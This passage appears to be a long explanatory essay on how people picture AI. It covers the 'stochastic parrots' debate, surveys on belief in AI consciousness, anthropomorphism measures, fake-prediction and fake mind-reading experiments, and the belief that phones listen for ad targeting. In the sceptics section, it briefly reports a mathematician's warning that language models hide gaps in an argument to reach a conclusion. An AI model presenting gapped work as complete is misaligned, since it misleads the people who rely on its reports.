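Someone who expects too little of a machine has a wrong mental model, as does someone who thinks it has feelings. The night before the Riemann announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. Professional forecasters had also still put the proof at 2035 a week earlier, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a comment in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those forecasters presumably knew more about AI than "it only predicts the next word", so such slogans cannot be the only reason people underestimate it.

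Aaronson gave his post on the news an ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many readers took it literally and scolded him for insulting the models. By then "stochastic parrots" had become a sign of which side a person was on, a use Bender had also complained about.

People can also keep underestimating a machine after it succeeds. In what is called the AI effect, observers stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in *Machines Who Think*. Chess was a standard example of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Critics then explained the win as brute force.

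The essay by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede may be a new instance. They propose that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so the Riemann result would not qualify. They have a case. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as almost unreadable, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to it still takes the central inequality from the Lean code without proving it in ordinary mathematical language. The demand was also not invented to keep machines out. Some mathematicians made a similar complaint in the 1970s about the proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked cases that no person could check by hand.

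People can redefine "proof" or "intelligence" to mean more than a correct result. But it is a mistake to infer from the new definition that a machine which has not "really" proved anything will also fail at the next task.

### Where the sceptics are right

Bender said in the 2024 interview that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance". This is a poor description of models that companies have since rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. Most questions can't be checked this way. For a medical worry, a summary of a quarrel or advice about a landlord, training depends heavily on what people liked to read, and a fluent wrong answer looks the same as a right one. Kontorovich quotes a warning from his fellow mathematician Kevin Buzzard that a language model will hide gaps in an argument to reach its conclusion. So the sceptics'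 advice to distrust fluent text holds even in mathematics when nobody has run a checker.

The word-prediction account misleads people about what the machine can achieve, but it helps them anticipate errors and privacy risks. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, the people who described the chatbot as a stochastic parrot were the most likely to realise that their messages might become training data. Someone who thinks in terms of likely words can also see why a chatbot might invent a plausible book title.

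Whether a model has any access to meaning is a separate dispute, and experiments can settle part of it. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models in plain English, without example sentences. They chose rules that made the right output unlikely given the ordinary statistics of text. A system that relied only on which words usually occur together should have drifted back to familiar wording. Instead, the models tended to move in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model. Many attempts failed, and the models remained strongly biased toward familiar wording. The researchers claim only that models can form some abstractions from meaning, not that they understand as people do. That is enough to refute the strong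 version of the parrot thesis, but it does not affect Bender's points about accountability.

### Are "simulator" and "functional understanding" any better?

Lin instead calls language models simulators of discourse and task performance, with "functional understanding" but without human-like understanding. These phrases could become slogans too. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums, so people can't tell from the word "simulator" which results to rely on. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners, and that the imitation counts as reasoning. The argument also matters for policy, since people who picture a language model as a parrot may see little need to regulate it.

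Lin defines "functional understanding" roughly as the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, so using it to explain why a model does well is circular. Test scores may not establish that a model has it, either. Bender, Gebru and colleagues pointed out that earlier models had passed tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues, and did worse when researchers removed those clues. On the other side of the debate, *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that "grounded meaning" is itself a requirement taken from particular theories of language.

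Lin's terms come with a more useful instruction, to name the product, its tools and settings, and the task before claiming what it can do. People can follow it without deciding what understanding is. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) goes further. It accepts the parrot thesis in full and argues that regulators should ask whose views these systems reproduce and whose they suppress. Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised the same concern about training data in 2021, in the paper people now remember for comparing language models to parrots.

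## How many people believe that AI has a mind, and what leads them to?

It is hard to say how many people believe that an AI has a mind, because "mind" covers several abilities and researchers count uncertain answers in different ways. People tend to sense a mind behind any fluent text, which is partly why Emily Bender and her co-authors wrote about "stochastic parrots".

### Agency and experience

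Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested the common assumption that people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers analysed 2,399 surveys using factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together.

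The 18 capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience (including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness) and agency (including self-control, memory, planning and thought). Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%, so a single scale from less mind to more would work nearly as well for most characters. God was a clear exception, rated high in agency and low in experience. Kismet was rated moderate in agency and low in experience.

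Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgments. When respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, experience had the stronger correlation (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). So a person who thinks that a chatbot plans may hold it responsible for a bad answer without worrying about its welfare.

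### What surveys have found

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. According to Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, participants read a description of consciousness and then estimated the probability that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave a probability above zero. More frequent users of such tools tended to attribute more consciousness to them.

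This way of counting puts someone who answers 2%, because nobody can be sure, in the same group as someone who answers 95%. News coverage made the finding sound stronger. Live Science ran the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, but the finding was only that most participants allowed some possibility of this.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They described subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, such as sights, sounds, pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view. Among members of the public asked about specific dates, the median estimate of the chance that an AI system already had subjective experience was 5%. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The median rose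 to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100.

The two surveys' results are more consistent than they seem. If the median answer is 5%, at least half of respondents answered above zero, and Colombatto and Fleming's method would count them as attributing some consciousness to AI. Most Americans in both surveys probably thought AI consciousness was possible but unlikely.

Shevlin describes an international survey by Global Dialogues that used stronger wording. About a third of more than 3,000 people across 70 countries said they had at some point "believed their AI chatbot to be sentient or conscious". Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and Southern Europeans were more open to the idea. The one-third figure still doesn't measure how many people believe it now, since "at some point" includes people who believed it only briefly.

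### What people compare AI to

These surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether belief in AI minds is growing. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a new sample of about 1,000 Americans the same question in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024: "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", and the researchers told them that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking.

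The researchers discarded invalid entries, including 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by similarity of meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20. The most common groups compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Smaller groups compared it to a child (4%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%).

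Some participants separated agency from experience without being prompted. One compared AI to a human brain that "operates without emotions", and another to a genius friend with little emotional capacity. Both described a machine that can think but feels little or nothing, similar to the earlier ratings of Kismet. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) also distinguish believing that a model has emotions or consciousness from believing that it can reason and plan.

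Over the period, people more often compared AI to a teacher, friend, assistant or god, and less often to a search engine or computer. The share of metaphors that the researchers' software classed as human-like rose by 34%. The metaphors' warmth, meaning how friendly and caring they made AI sound, rose by 41%, while the competence they implied fell by 8%.

The 34% is a relative increase. A rise from 30 to about 40 human-like metaphors per 100 would produce it, so it does not mean that an extra third of Americans now see AI as human-like. The warmth figure is harder to interpret because the software scored each metaphor from -1 to 1, by comparing its meaning with lists of warm and cold words. If the average starts near zero, a tiny change becomes a large percentage. New people answered each month, so the study can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

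### Measuring human-likeness with pronouns

The human-likeness score comes from an earlier method described by Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*. It relies on the fact that English speakers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". The method has four steps:

1. Find a sentence that mentions the thing, and hide the words that name it.
2. Use a language model trained to fill gaps to calculate how likely each possible word is in the gap.
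3. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, then those of the non-human pronouns.
4. Divide the first total by the second and take the natural logarithm.

As a formula, for a sentence s:

A(s) = ln( P_human(s) / P_non-human(s) )

Hiding the name in "The chatbot refused to help me" leaves "___ refused to help me." Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.24 and "it" 0.18 (invented numbers, with other pronouns left out). The human pronouns total 0.54, three times the probability of "it", so the sentence presents the chatbot as human rather than non-human by odds of three to one. The score is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 1 means about 2.7 to one.

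If the text has a second sentence, "I closed the chatbot," and "him" and "her" together get 0.02 while "it" gets 0.40, the ratio is 0.05 and the score is about -3.00. The average for the two sentences is -0.95, so overall the text describes the chatbot as a thing. But researchers can also use a yes/no version, which counts a text as anthropomorphic if any sentence scores above zero, and this text would count because its first sentence does. Percentages such as those in the metaphor study come from this yes/no version.

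Researchers often use anthropomorphic language themselves. Using a yes/no measure, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found it in 40% of research abstracts by December 2024, up from 34% in January 2023. Among abstracts that mentioned language models, the share had reached 48%.

To check the original measure, two of its designers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that contained anthropomorphism. The marked sentences were more likely than the others to have above-average scores. However, the score depends on how a sentence is worded, whatever its writer believes. One high-scoring example in the *AnthroScore* paper states that large language models "don't actually think" and tend to make elementary mistakes. People make mistakes, so the sentence scores as human-like even though its writer denies that the models think.

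The warmth score has a similar weakness. One participant in the metaphor study described AI as a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding, and the software gave this description a positive warmth score. Averages over thousands of metaphors can still show a trend, but a single score is poor evidence of what one person thinks.

### Who uses human-like metaphors, and who trusts AI

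Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, non-white participants more than white ones, and people over 37 more than younger adults. Non-white and older participants also trusted AI more, but women trusted it less than men did, and their metaphors portrayed it as less warm and less competent. Groups that described AI as more human-like therefore did not always trust it more, since a human-like metaphor, such as a thief, can be negative.

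*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026) gives some support to the finding about age. Generation Z rated the models lowest for human-likeness, about 1.1 points below average on a 25-point scale, while Millennials and Baby Boomers rated them about half a point above average. These gaps are small, and the ratings do not rise steadily with age, since Generation X did not differ from the average. Systems that spoke as well as wrote received slightly higher ratings.

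Cheng and colleagues tested how well the metaphors predicted trust by adding information to a statistical model in three stages. At each stage they measured how much of the variation in trust between people the model explained.

| Information in the model | Variation in trust explained | Variation in willingness to use AI explained |
|---|---|---|
| Month, age, gender, race and how often the person uses AI | 12% | 10% |
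| The same, plus which of the 20 metaphors they gave | 15% | 12% |
| The same, plus the metaphor's human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% | 18% |

Adding people's one-sentence descriptions of what AI is like to the model raised the explained variation in trust from 12% to 21%. In the full model, frequent use was the strongest predictor of trust, and warmth and competence had effects of similar size. Human-likeness had a smaller effect. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

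Participants wrote the metaphor before they rated their trust, so writing it may have influenced the rating. Even without that problem, the study could not show whether the metaphor caused the trust, because people who already trust AI may choose more favorable metaphors.

### Which replies seem conscious

The metaphor study shows that people have come to describe AI in more human terms, but not what in a chatbot's replies makes it seem human. For *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Kang, Yun and colleagues took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including self-reflection, expression of emotion, knowledge and fluency. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each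 one seemed.

The researchers analysed each person's ratings separately to find which features raised or lowered them. Suppose one reader's rating rises by 0.4 for each extra point of self-reflection and falls by 0.3 for each extra point of knowledge. If the other features were equal, a passage with 5 for self-reflection and 2 for knowledge would get 2.2 points more from this reader than a passage with 1 and 4.

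For 82 of the 123 people, the eight features predicted the ratings better than chance. Self-reflection clearly raised the ratings given by 39 of them, and expressed emotion clearly raised those given by 35. Knowledge was the main feature that lowered ratings, clearly so for 39 people. A chatbot that reflects on its own experience will therefore seem more conscious to many readers than one that explains the causes of the First World War.

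The same feature could also affect people's ratings in opposite ways. When the researchers sorted the 82 people into seven groups with similar patterns, fluent language lowered the ratings in one group and raised them in another. Some readers may take polished wording as a sign of a mind and others as a sign of a machine. For the remaining 41 people, the researchers found no reliable link between the features and the ratings.

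Chatbots may vary less than people do in their judgments about AI consciousness. In *AI models as consciousness attributors*, Kang and Kim (2026) had nine language models rate the same passages that people had rated. Of 270 runs, 268 matched just one of the seven human groups, the one that gave most weight to self-reflection. A person who asks a chatbot whether another AI is conscious may therefore hear only that group's pattern of judgment.

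Single passages can't capture everything that affects people in a long conversation, such as a gradual change of tone. Chatbot users in the Global Dialogues survey were influenced more by such a change, or by an unprompted question that seemed curious, than by expressions of empathy. The South Korean sample was also small, and more than nine in ten participants had a university degree.

All of these cues depend on language. Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, suggest that people readily assume something has feelings once it shows signs such as fluent speech and talk about itself, but attribute little feeling to fish and octopuses, which lack these signs, despite evidence that they may feel pain. This idea fits the South Korean results, but the paper brings together earlier findings and does not test it directly.

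### Does using chatbots create the belief?

In the South Korean study, people who used chatbots more often, or scored higher for knowledge of language models, thought AI consciousness more likely (correlations of 0.31 and 0.34). The link with knowledge is surprising under the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which holds that knowing how a machine works gives people an alternative to explaining it in human terms. The knowledge score combined six items marked from 0 to 3, a format that suggests self-ratings. If so, a high score may reflect confidence more than understanding. The correlation with use could also arise because people who think a chatbot might be conscious have more reason to talk to it.

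*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* tested whether using AI changes how people see it. Over several days, 52 people chatted with an AI as they would with a friend and, for comparison, also spent time writing a journal. They rated AI chatbots as more alive after the chats (3.28) than after journaling (3.00), though the researchers classed the evidence for this difference as weak. The participants did not rate chatbots as clearly more human-like, and did not like them any better. A few days of friendly conversation may have a small effect, but this experiment gives no sign that it convinces people who doubt that AI has a mind.

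### What a "yes" can mean

Shevlin distinguishes people who literally mean that an AI has thoughts or feelings from people who say so playfully, as they might about a character in a novel. His test is whether the speaker would stand by the words on reflection. He thinks the Google engineer Blake Lemoine was speaking literally when he announced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was conscious. Lemoine also tried to get the model legal representation, and few people would take such risks if they were speaking figuratively. Google later dismissed him.

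Most users never face a choice like that, so researchers have to judge from their words. A "yes" might be a literal belief, a hedge by someone who can't rule the idea out, or a figure of speech. According to a review that *The Embodied Hijack* cites, users often attribute beliefs and intentions to systems that they admit have none. The methods differ in how well they separate these meanings:

| Method | What can count as a "yes" | Separates belief from a hedge? | Separates belief from a figure of speech? |
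|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming: the probability that ChatGPT is conscious | Any answer above zero | Not when all such answers count together | Fairly well, because people read a description of consciousness first |
| Dreksler and colleagues: the probability that any AI system has experience | No cut-off, since they report the median and mean | Yes, because 5% and 95% remain distinct | Fairly well, for the same reason |
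| Global Dialogues: ever having believed it | One past occasion | Partly, because doubtful people may remember a passing impression | Partly |
| Cheng and colleagues: "AI is like ..." | A sentence that suits "he" or "she" | No | No, because the researchers asked for a metaphor |
| Kang and colleagues: rating passages | A higher score on a five-point scale | Partly | Partly, because a passage can seem conscious to a reader who doubts that it is |

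The context in which people are asked also affects their answers. After rating all 99 passages, the South Korean participants were asked how likely it was that the AI was conscious, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 9% chose the lowest answer, while 46% chose 4 or 5. These answers are far from the American median of 5%. The countries and scales differed, but spending about an hour on passages about an AI's thoughts and feelings could also make consciousness seem more plausible. Chiarella and colleagues note evidence that people may form such judgments on the spot and change them depending on a question's wording or timing.

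People who literally mean "yes" when asked whether AI is conscious may also have something other than phenomenal consciousness in mind. Live Science reports that people without training do not understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. Someone may call a chatbot "conscious" and mean only that it notices what they type and responds sensibly.

### Experts disagree too

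There is no agreed answer on whether AI is conscious, so pollsters can't mark beliefs about it as wrong the way they could mark "it looks up the exact answer in a database". Shevlin describes experts as deeply divided. Some philosophers hold that genuine mental states require consciousness or an evolutionary history, which would rule out today's chatbots. Chiarella and colleagues see belief in conscious chatbots as an overestimate, because language models have no body, senses or emotions. Other researchers have proposed technical signs of consciousness to look for in AI systems, and some argue that even a realistic possibility of experience justifies precautions. Anthropic has begun to assess whether the welfare of its models could matter, while Microsoft's head of AI has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous".

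Shevlin sets consciousness aside and argues that language models might have limited, graded versions of beliefs and desires. If so, a user who says that a chatbot "wants" to please them could be partly right even if the chatbot feels nothing. Dennett made a similar argument about the thermostat.

AI researchers are not specialists in consciousness, but their views resemble the public's. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave a median chance of 1% that an AI system already had subjective experience, and 70% that one would by 2100. They gave a median chance of 10% that no AI system ever would, compared with the public's 25%.

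The groups differed more over which jobs require a mind. Most members of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to be a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. If people still assume that such work requires subjective experience as AI does more of it, some will conclude from how well AI does these jobs that it has feelings.

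## Why do people think that machines listen to them or read their minds?

People may think a machine knows their thoughts even if they doubt that it has a mind. For example, they may recognise themselves in a program's description of their character, or see an advert for something they mentioned an hour ago. Pea's programming students expected the computer to work out what they meant from the code they typed, whereas the people in this section think machines know things they never typed in. Psychologists have studied how easily people come to believe this by giving them fake predictions and a fake mind-reading machine.

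### Predictions written in advance

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) told 238 adults they would receive personal predictions about how they would invest money. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions, supposedly drawn from astrology, from their personality and from an AI's analysis of their behaviour.

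None of the predictions used the participants' answers. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn less. All participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The prediction describes me very well."

People gave the favourable AI prediction an average validity rating of about 5.1 and found it slightly more personal than valid. They rated the astrological version 0.66 points lower and the personality version about the same as the AI one. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower on validity than favourable ones, which puts the unfavourable AI version at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. The researchers concluded that people generally found the predictions convincing, but this is clearly true only of the favourable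 ones.

Part of the explanation is the Barnum effect, the tendency to take vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. In the classic demonstration, published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what they thought were individual personality sketches. The sketches were all identical, but the students rated their accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. In the investment study, people who received the favourable prediction were similarly told that they had a good grasp of their emotions, especially about money. Most people can remember a time when that was true of them, so they supply the personal detail themselves, much as ELIZA's users supplied the understanding.

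The researchers expected analytical thinkers to be more discerning, and measured this with trick questions and questions about whether people enjoy thinking hard. They also asked about belief in the paranormal and attitudes to AI. To compare the results, one can ask how much the rating of the AI prediction changes between an average person and someone one standard deviation (a typical gap between people) higher on each measure:

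| Measure | Approximate change in perceived validity |
|---|---|
| Belief in the paranormal | +0.4 points |
| Positive attitude to AI | +0.35 points |
| Analytical thinking | +0.2 points, which could be chance |

Paranormal belief and enthusiasm for AI predicted belief better than thinking style did, though none of the effects was large. Self-reported familiarity with AI made no detectable difference.

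The comparison with superstition needs some caution. People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one, but the two were nearly identical apart from their opening sentences, so someone who thinks of themselves as a rational investor could rate both highly without being superstitious. The paranormal scale also included items such as "I believe in God," and participants answered it after rating the predictions.

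### A brain scanner made from a hair dryer

In *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) studied what happens when a machine appears to read people's minds. They built a fake brain scanner from discarded medical parts and the dome of an old salon hair dryer, and told 58 undergraduates that it could read thoughts. Each student chose and wrote down a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, then pocketed the note. The student then sat under the dome and thought of each item in turn while a screen showed rotating slices of a brain. At the end, the computer displayed the four choices, which the experimenter had learned through a magician's trick.

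About 76% of the 58 students rated the scanner's believability at 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 6. Of the 58, 26 were taking an advanced course on the limits of brain imaging. Their professor, Amir Raz, had repeatedly told them that mind-reading was impossible, tested them on it in the exam, and talked about his own past as a stage mind-reader. Even so, about 65% of them gave the scanner a rating of 4 or more, compared with roughly 84% of the other students. After the demonstration, both groups were more willing to think that the scanner could read more complex thoughts.

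The students' reasoning was better than these figures suggest. If every number is equally likely, the chance of guessing both a two-digit and a three-digit number correctly is 1 in 81,000, so luck was not a plausible explanation. People in a university laboratory had just given the students the only other explanation they knew, and most did not think of a trick. Ali and colleagues accept that deferring to specialists may have been reasonable. They could not tell whether the brain-scanning equipment or the laboratory setting persuaded people more.

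### How many people think their phone listens

Many people have had a similar experience outside the laboratory. They talk about a product, then see an advert for it, and cannot think how the advertiser could have known except by listening through the phone's microphone.

*My phone must be listening!* (Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2023 survey in which 886 people in three countries judged several explanations for adverts that seem to reflect people's conversations. At least somewhat likely was the rating that 72% of Americans gave to the idea that a device was listening, compared with 56% of Dutch and 57% of Polish respondents. In a survey of 1,000 US adults reported in Vibe's *70% of Americans think their phone is listening to their conversations* (2026), 31% said their phone was definitely listening. Vibe sells targeted advertising, so it benefits if people accept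 that its methods involve no microphones, but its overall figure of 70% is close to the 72% in the academic survey.

Estimates of how many people believe their devices listen to them depend on the wording of the question. VideoWeek describes a June 2021 YouGov poll in which two-thirds of British adults recalled an advert that followed a conversation. Only 34% of those people, or about 23% of all adults, blamed a listening device. The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads* says that two-thirds of smartphone users in India believe private conversations influence their adverts, but this is based on the 67% who reported noticing such adverts, which doesn't show what they thought caused them.

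People can also hold several explanations at once. Segijn and colleagues' American respondents rated the likelihood of listening at 4.7 out of 7 on average, and rated three other explanations at about 5.0 each: that the conversation had made the advert more noticeable, that the company had data on their interests, and that they had searched for something similar. When asked to explain such adverts in their own words, 47% of the Americans who had received one mentioned listening. A few people gave stranger explanations, including "magic" in the United States and "thoughts" in Poland.

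In all three countries, people who thought that organisations hide their true motives and that secret groups influence politics were more likely to believe that machines listen to them (correlations of 0.28 to 0.38). People who had seen adverts related to their conversations more often, or sooner after a conversation, also believed it more. Being good with technology made no difference. Some respondents argued that the adverts matched their conversations too often to be chance, that the product was too unusual, or that the advert came within two minutes. These are sensible reasons to doubt coincidence, but they aren't specific evidence that a microphone was listening.

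### What tests of apps found

In the best-known technical test, *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) looked for Android apps that secretly sent recordings over the internet. They first examined 17,260 apps to see which asked for access to the camera or microphone and which contained code to use them. They then ran 9,100 of the apps with software that pressed buttons automatically, captured what the apps sent, and searched it for pictures, video and sound.

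They found 21 cases of an app sending pictures or video, and none of an app sending sound. They counted 12 of the 21 as leaks, because users would not have expected the transfer or because the app sent the files unencrypted. A food-delivery app, for instance, recorded its own screen while people used it and sent the video, which included the user's zip code, to an analytics company.

This is good evidence that covert recording was not common among ordinary apps, but it doesn't rule out listening. The researchers did not examine what apps do in the background, which is when people suspect their phones of listening. A search for sound files would also miss an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. The researchers warned that they might have missed some cases (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

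Phones have since made secret recording harder. In 2020, iPhones began to show a coloured dot when an app uses the microphone, and Android phones added a similar sign in 2021. The programmer Willison (2026) has argued against the belief for years. One of his main reasons is that nobody has produced an experiment showing that phones secretly record people.

### Cases that gave the belief some basis

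Companies have used microphones in ways that users did not expect. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic beacons, sounds too high for people to hear. Marketers played these sounds on websites and in shops, and one advertising company used them to find out what people watched on television. The apps did not need to understand speech, but a person who said "this app is using my microphone for advertising" would have been right.

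Voice assistants have also recorded conversations by accident. An assistant such as Apple's Siri starts recording when its software detects a phrase like "Hey Siri", but the software makes mistakes. According to a whistleblower's account in Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, the sound of a zip could set it off. Contractors listened to some of the recordings to check Siri's performance, and Apple had not clearly told users about this. Apple stopped the programme in 2019 and apologised. It later settled a lawsuit, but told Axios (2025) that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

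Google agreed to a similar settlement in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users accused the company of recording private conversations through its assistant and using them to target adverts. The deal covers people whose recordings went to an outside company for review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit* (2026). It was still a proposal in late August, according to Weaver's *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* (2026). These cases show that devices recorded people by mistake and that strangers heard some of the recordings. They do not establish that the recordings were used to target adverts, because a company can settle without a court deciding whether the accusation is true.

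Cox Media Group, an American media company, openly claimed to do what people feared. It offered small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI to pick out relevant conversations from smart devices. In May 2026 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that Cox and two partners would pay $930,000 to settle charges of deceiving their customers. According to the agency's complaints, the service used no voice data, and the companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the agency made the settlement final in August. The businesses that paid for the service apparently found the claim as believable as the public does.

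### How an advert can follow a conversation without a microphone

Suppose Maya and Tom share a flat. Over dinner Tom talks about a tent, and an hour later Maya, who has never searched for one, sees an advert for tents on her phone. This could happen as follows:

1. The evening before, Tom looks at tents on a shop's website. The page contains a small piece of tracking code, which tells an advertising company that someone at this internet address is interested in tents.
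2. Maya's phone and Tom's laptop use the same home internet connection. The advertising company sees devices that regularly connect from one place and treats them as a household.
3. Tom mentions the tent at dinner because he has been looking at tents.
4. The advertising company shows the tent advert to other devices in the household, including Maya's phone.
5. Maya notices the advert because she has just been talking about tents. On another day she would have scrolled past it.

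Tom's search caused both the conversation and the advert. Maya sees only the conversation and then the advert, so she concludes that the conversation caused the advert. The New World gives this kind of shared connection as the reason people see adverts for things their flatmates have looked at.

Other signals can produce the same result. Location data can suggest that a phone's owner visits gyms and may therefore buy protein supplements. Advertisers can also use "lookalike modelling", showing adverts to people whose habits resemble those of existing customers. Two friends with similar tastes may talk about the same products and receive the same adverts without either of them searching. People also forget searches that advertising companies have recorded. Sometimes the advert comes before the conversation, as when someone half-sees it in the morning, mentions the product at lunch without knowing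 why, and notices the advert properly in the evening.

### How many coincidences to expect

Some matches need no explanation beyond chance, and a rough calculation shows how many. Suppose that a person looks at 50 adverts a day and mentions five products aloud. Suppose also that there are 5,000 kinds of product, all equally likely to appear in an advert. The chance that a given advert matches one of the day's five products is 5 in 5,000, or 0.001. The expected number of matches in a year is then:

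50 adverts × 365 days × 0.001 ≈ 18

About half of these would appear before the conversation, when nobody would think of them as suspicious, which leaves nine. Respondents who thought the product was too unusual for coincidence would want a stricter test, so the second row counts only exact matches among 100,000 products:

| What counts as a match | Matches a year | Matches after the conversation |
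|---|---|---|
| The same kind of product, out of 5,000 | 18 | 9 |
| The exact product, out of 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Even on the stricter test, 1,000 people would together have about 450 such experiences a year, and they would tell their friends about them. The Americans in Segijn and colleagues' survey who had noticed such adverts typically recalled several in the past year, which is within the range of these figures.

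The inputs to the calculation are guesses. It uses 1% of the 5,000 adverts a day that marketers often say people see, a loose estimate that appears in Scientific American's *No, Your Phone Is Not Eavesdropping on You*. Advertisers also choose adverts to fit a person's interests, and people talk about their interests, so matches should be more common than in the table. But companies often show the same advert repeatedly, so matches would come in clusters and some people would have none for months.

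The calculation shows that such experiences would be common even if no phone listened, but it doesn't rule out that some phones do. A fair test would be to draw products at random from a long list, talk about half of them near the phone, say nothing about the other half, and count the adverts for each. Drawing at random removes any shared cause, such as Tom's search.

### What people think a feed does

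Social media users have sometimes made the opposite mistake, not knowing that a program was choosing what they saw. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and showed them which of their friends' posts Facebook had left out of their feeds. Of these users, 62.5% had not known that Facebook filtered the feed. Many were surprised and angry. Some had noticed that they no longer saw posts from certain friends or relatives and had assumed that those people were excluding them, when in fact Facebook had filtered out their posts. In a follow-up months later, participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but used the feed more actively and felt more in control of it.

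In 2016, a rumour spread that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter before anything had changed. In a study published in 2017, Michael DeVito and colleagues analysed 102,827 of these tweets and found that most complaints were about Twitter breaking users' expectations of what it was. Some users had only a general sense that algorithms ruin things, while others had a detailed theory of what the ranking would do, such as favour popular accounts. Users with more detailed theories made more specific complaints.

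More recently, researchers have found that some users see a feed as a reflection of their own personality and interests, while others think it holds back posts by certain groups of people. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, summarise this work and point out that such studies rarely check whether the users' theories are right. To check this, they showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm, then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher.

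People predicted a ranking best when it followed a single, coherent idea that came readily to mind and matched their own judgment of that idea. If any of these conditions failed, they did little better than guessing. The complexity of the algorithm did not matter in itself. People could predict a large language model's ranking if it followed a familiar idea, but they could not predict some rankings based simply on counts of particular words.

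Real feeds usually don't meet these conditions. They combine likes, shares, comments, recency and other signals, some of which users cannot see. One hidden signal is dwell time, the number of seconds a person spends on a post. Someone who paused over three videos about divorce and pressed nothing may be shaken when the app offers a fourth, because as far as they know they never told the app anything, and they may not remember pausing. The Barnum effect probably adds to the impression that the app is reading their mind, since a feed shows hundreds of posts and people remember the few that seem meant for them, although a feed, unlike a horoscope, does change in response to what the person does.

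### What companies can infer from data

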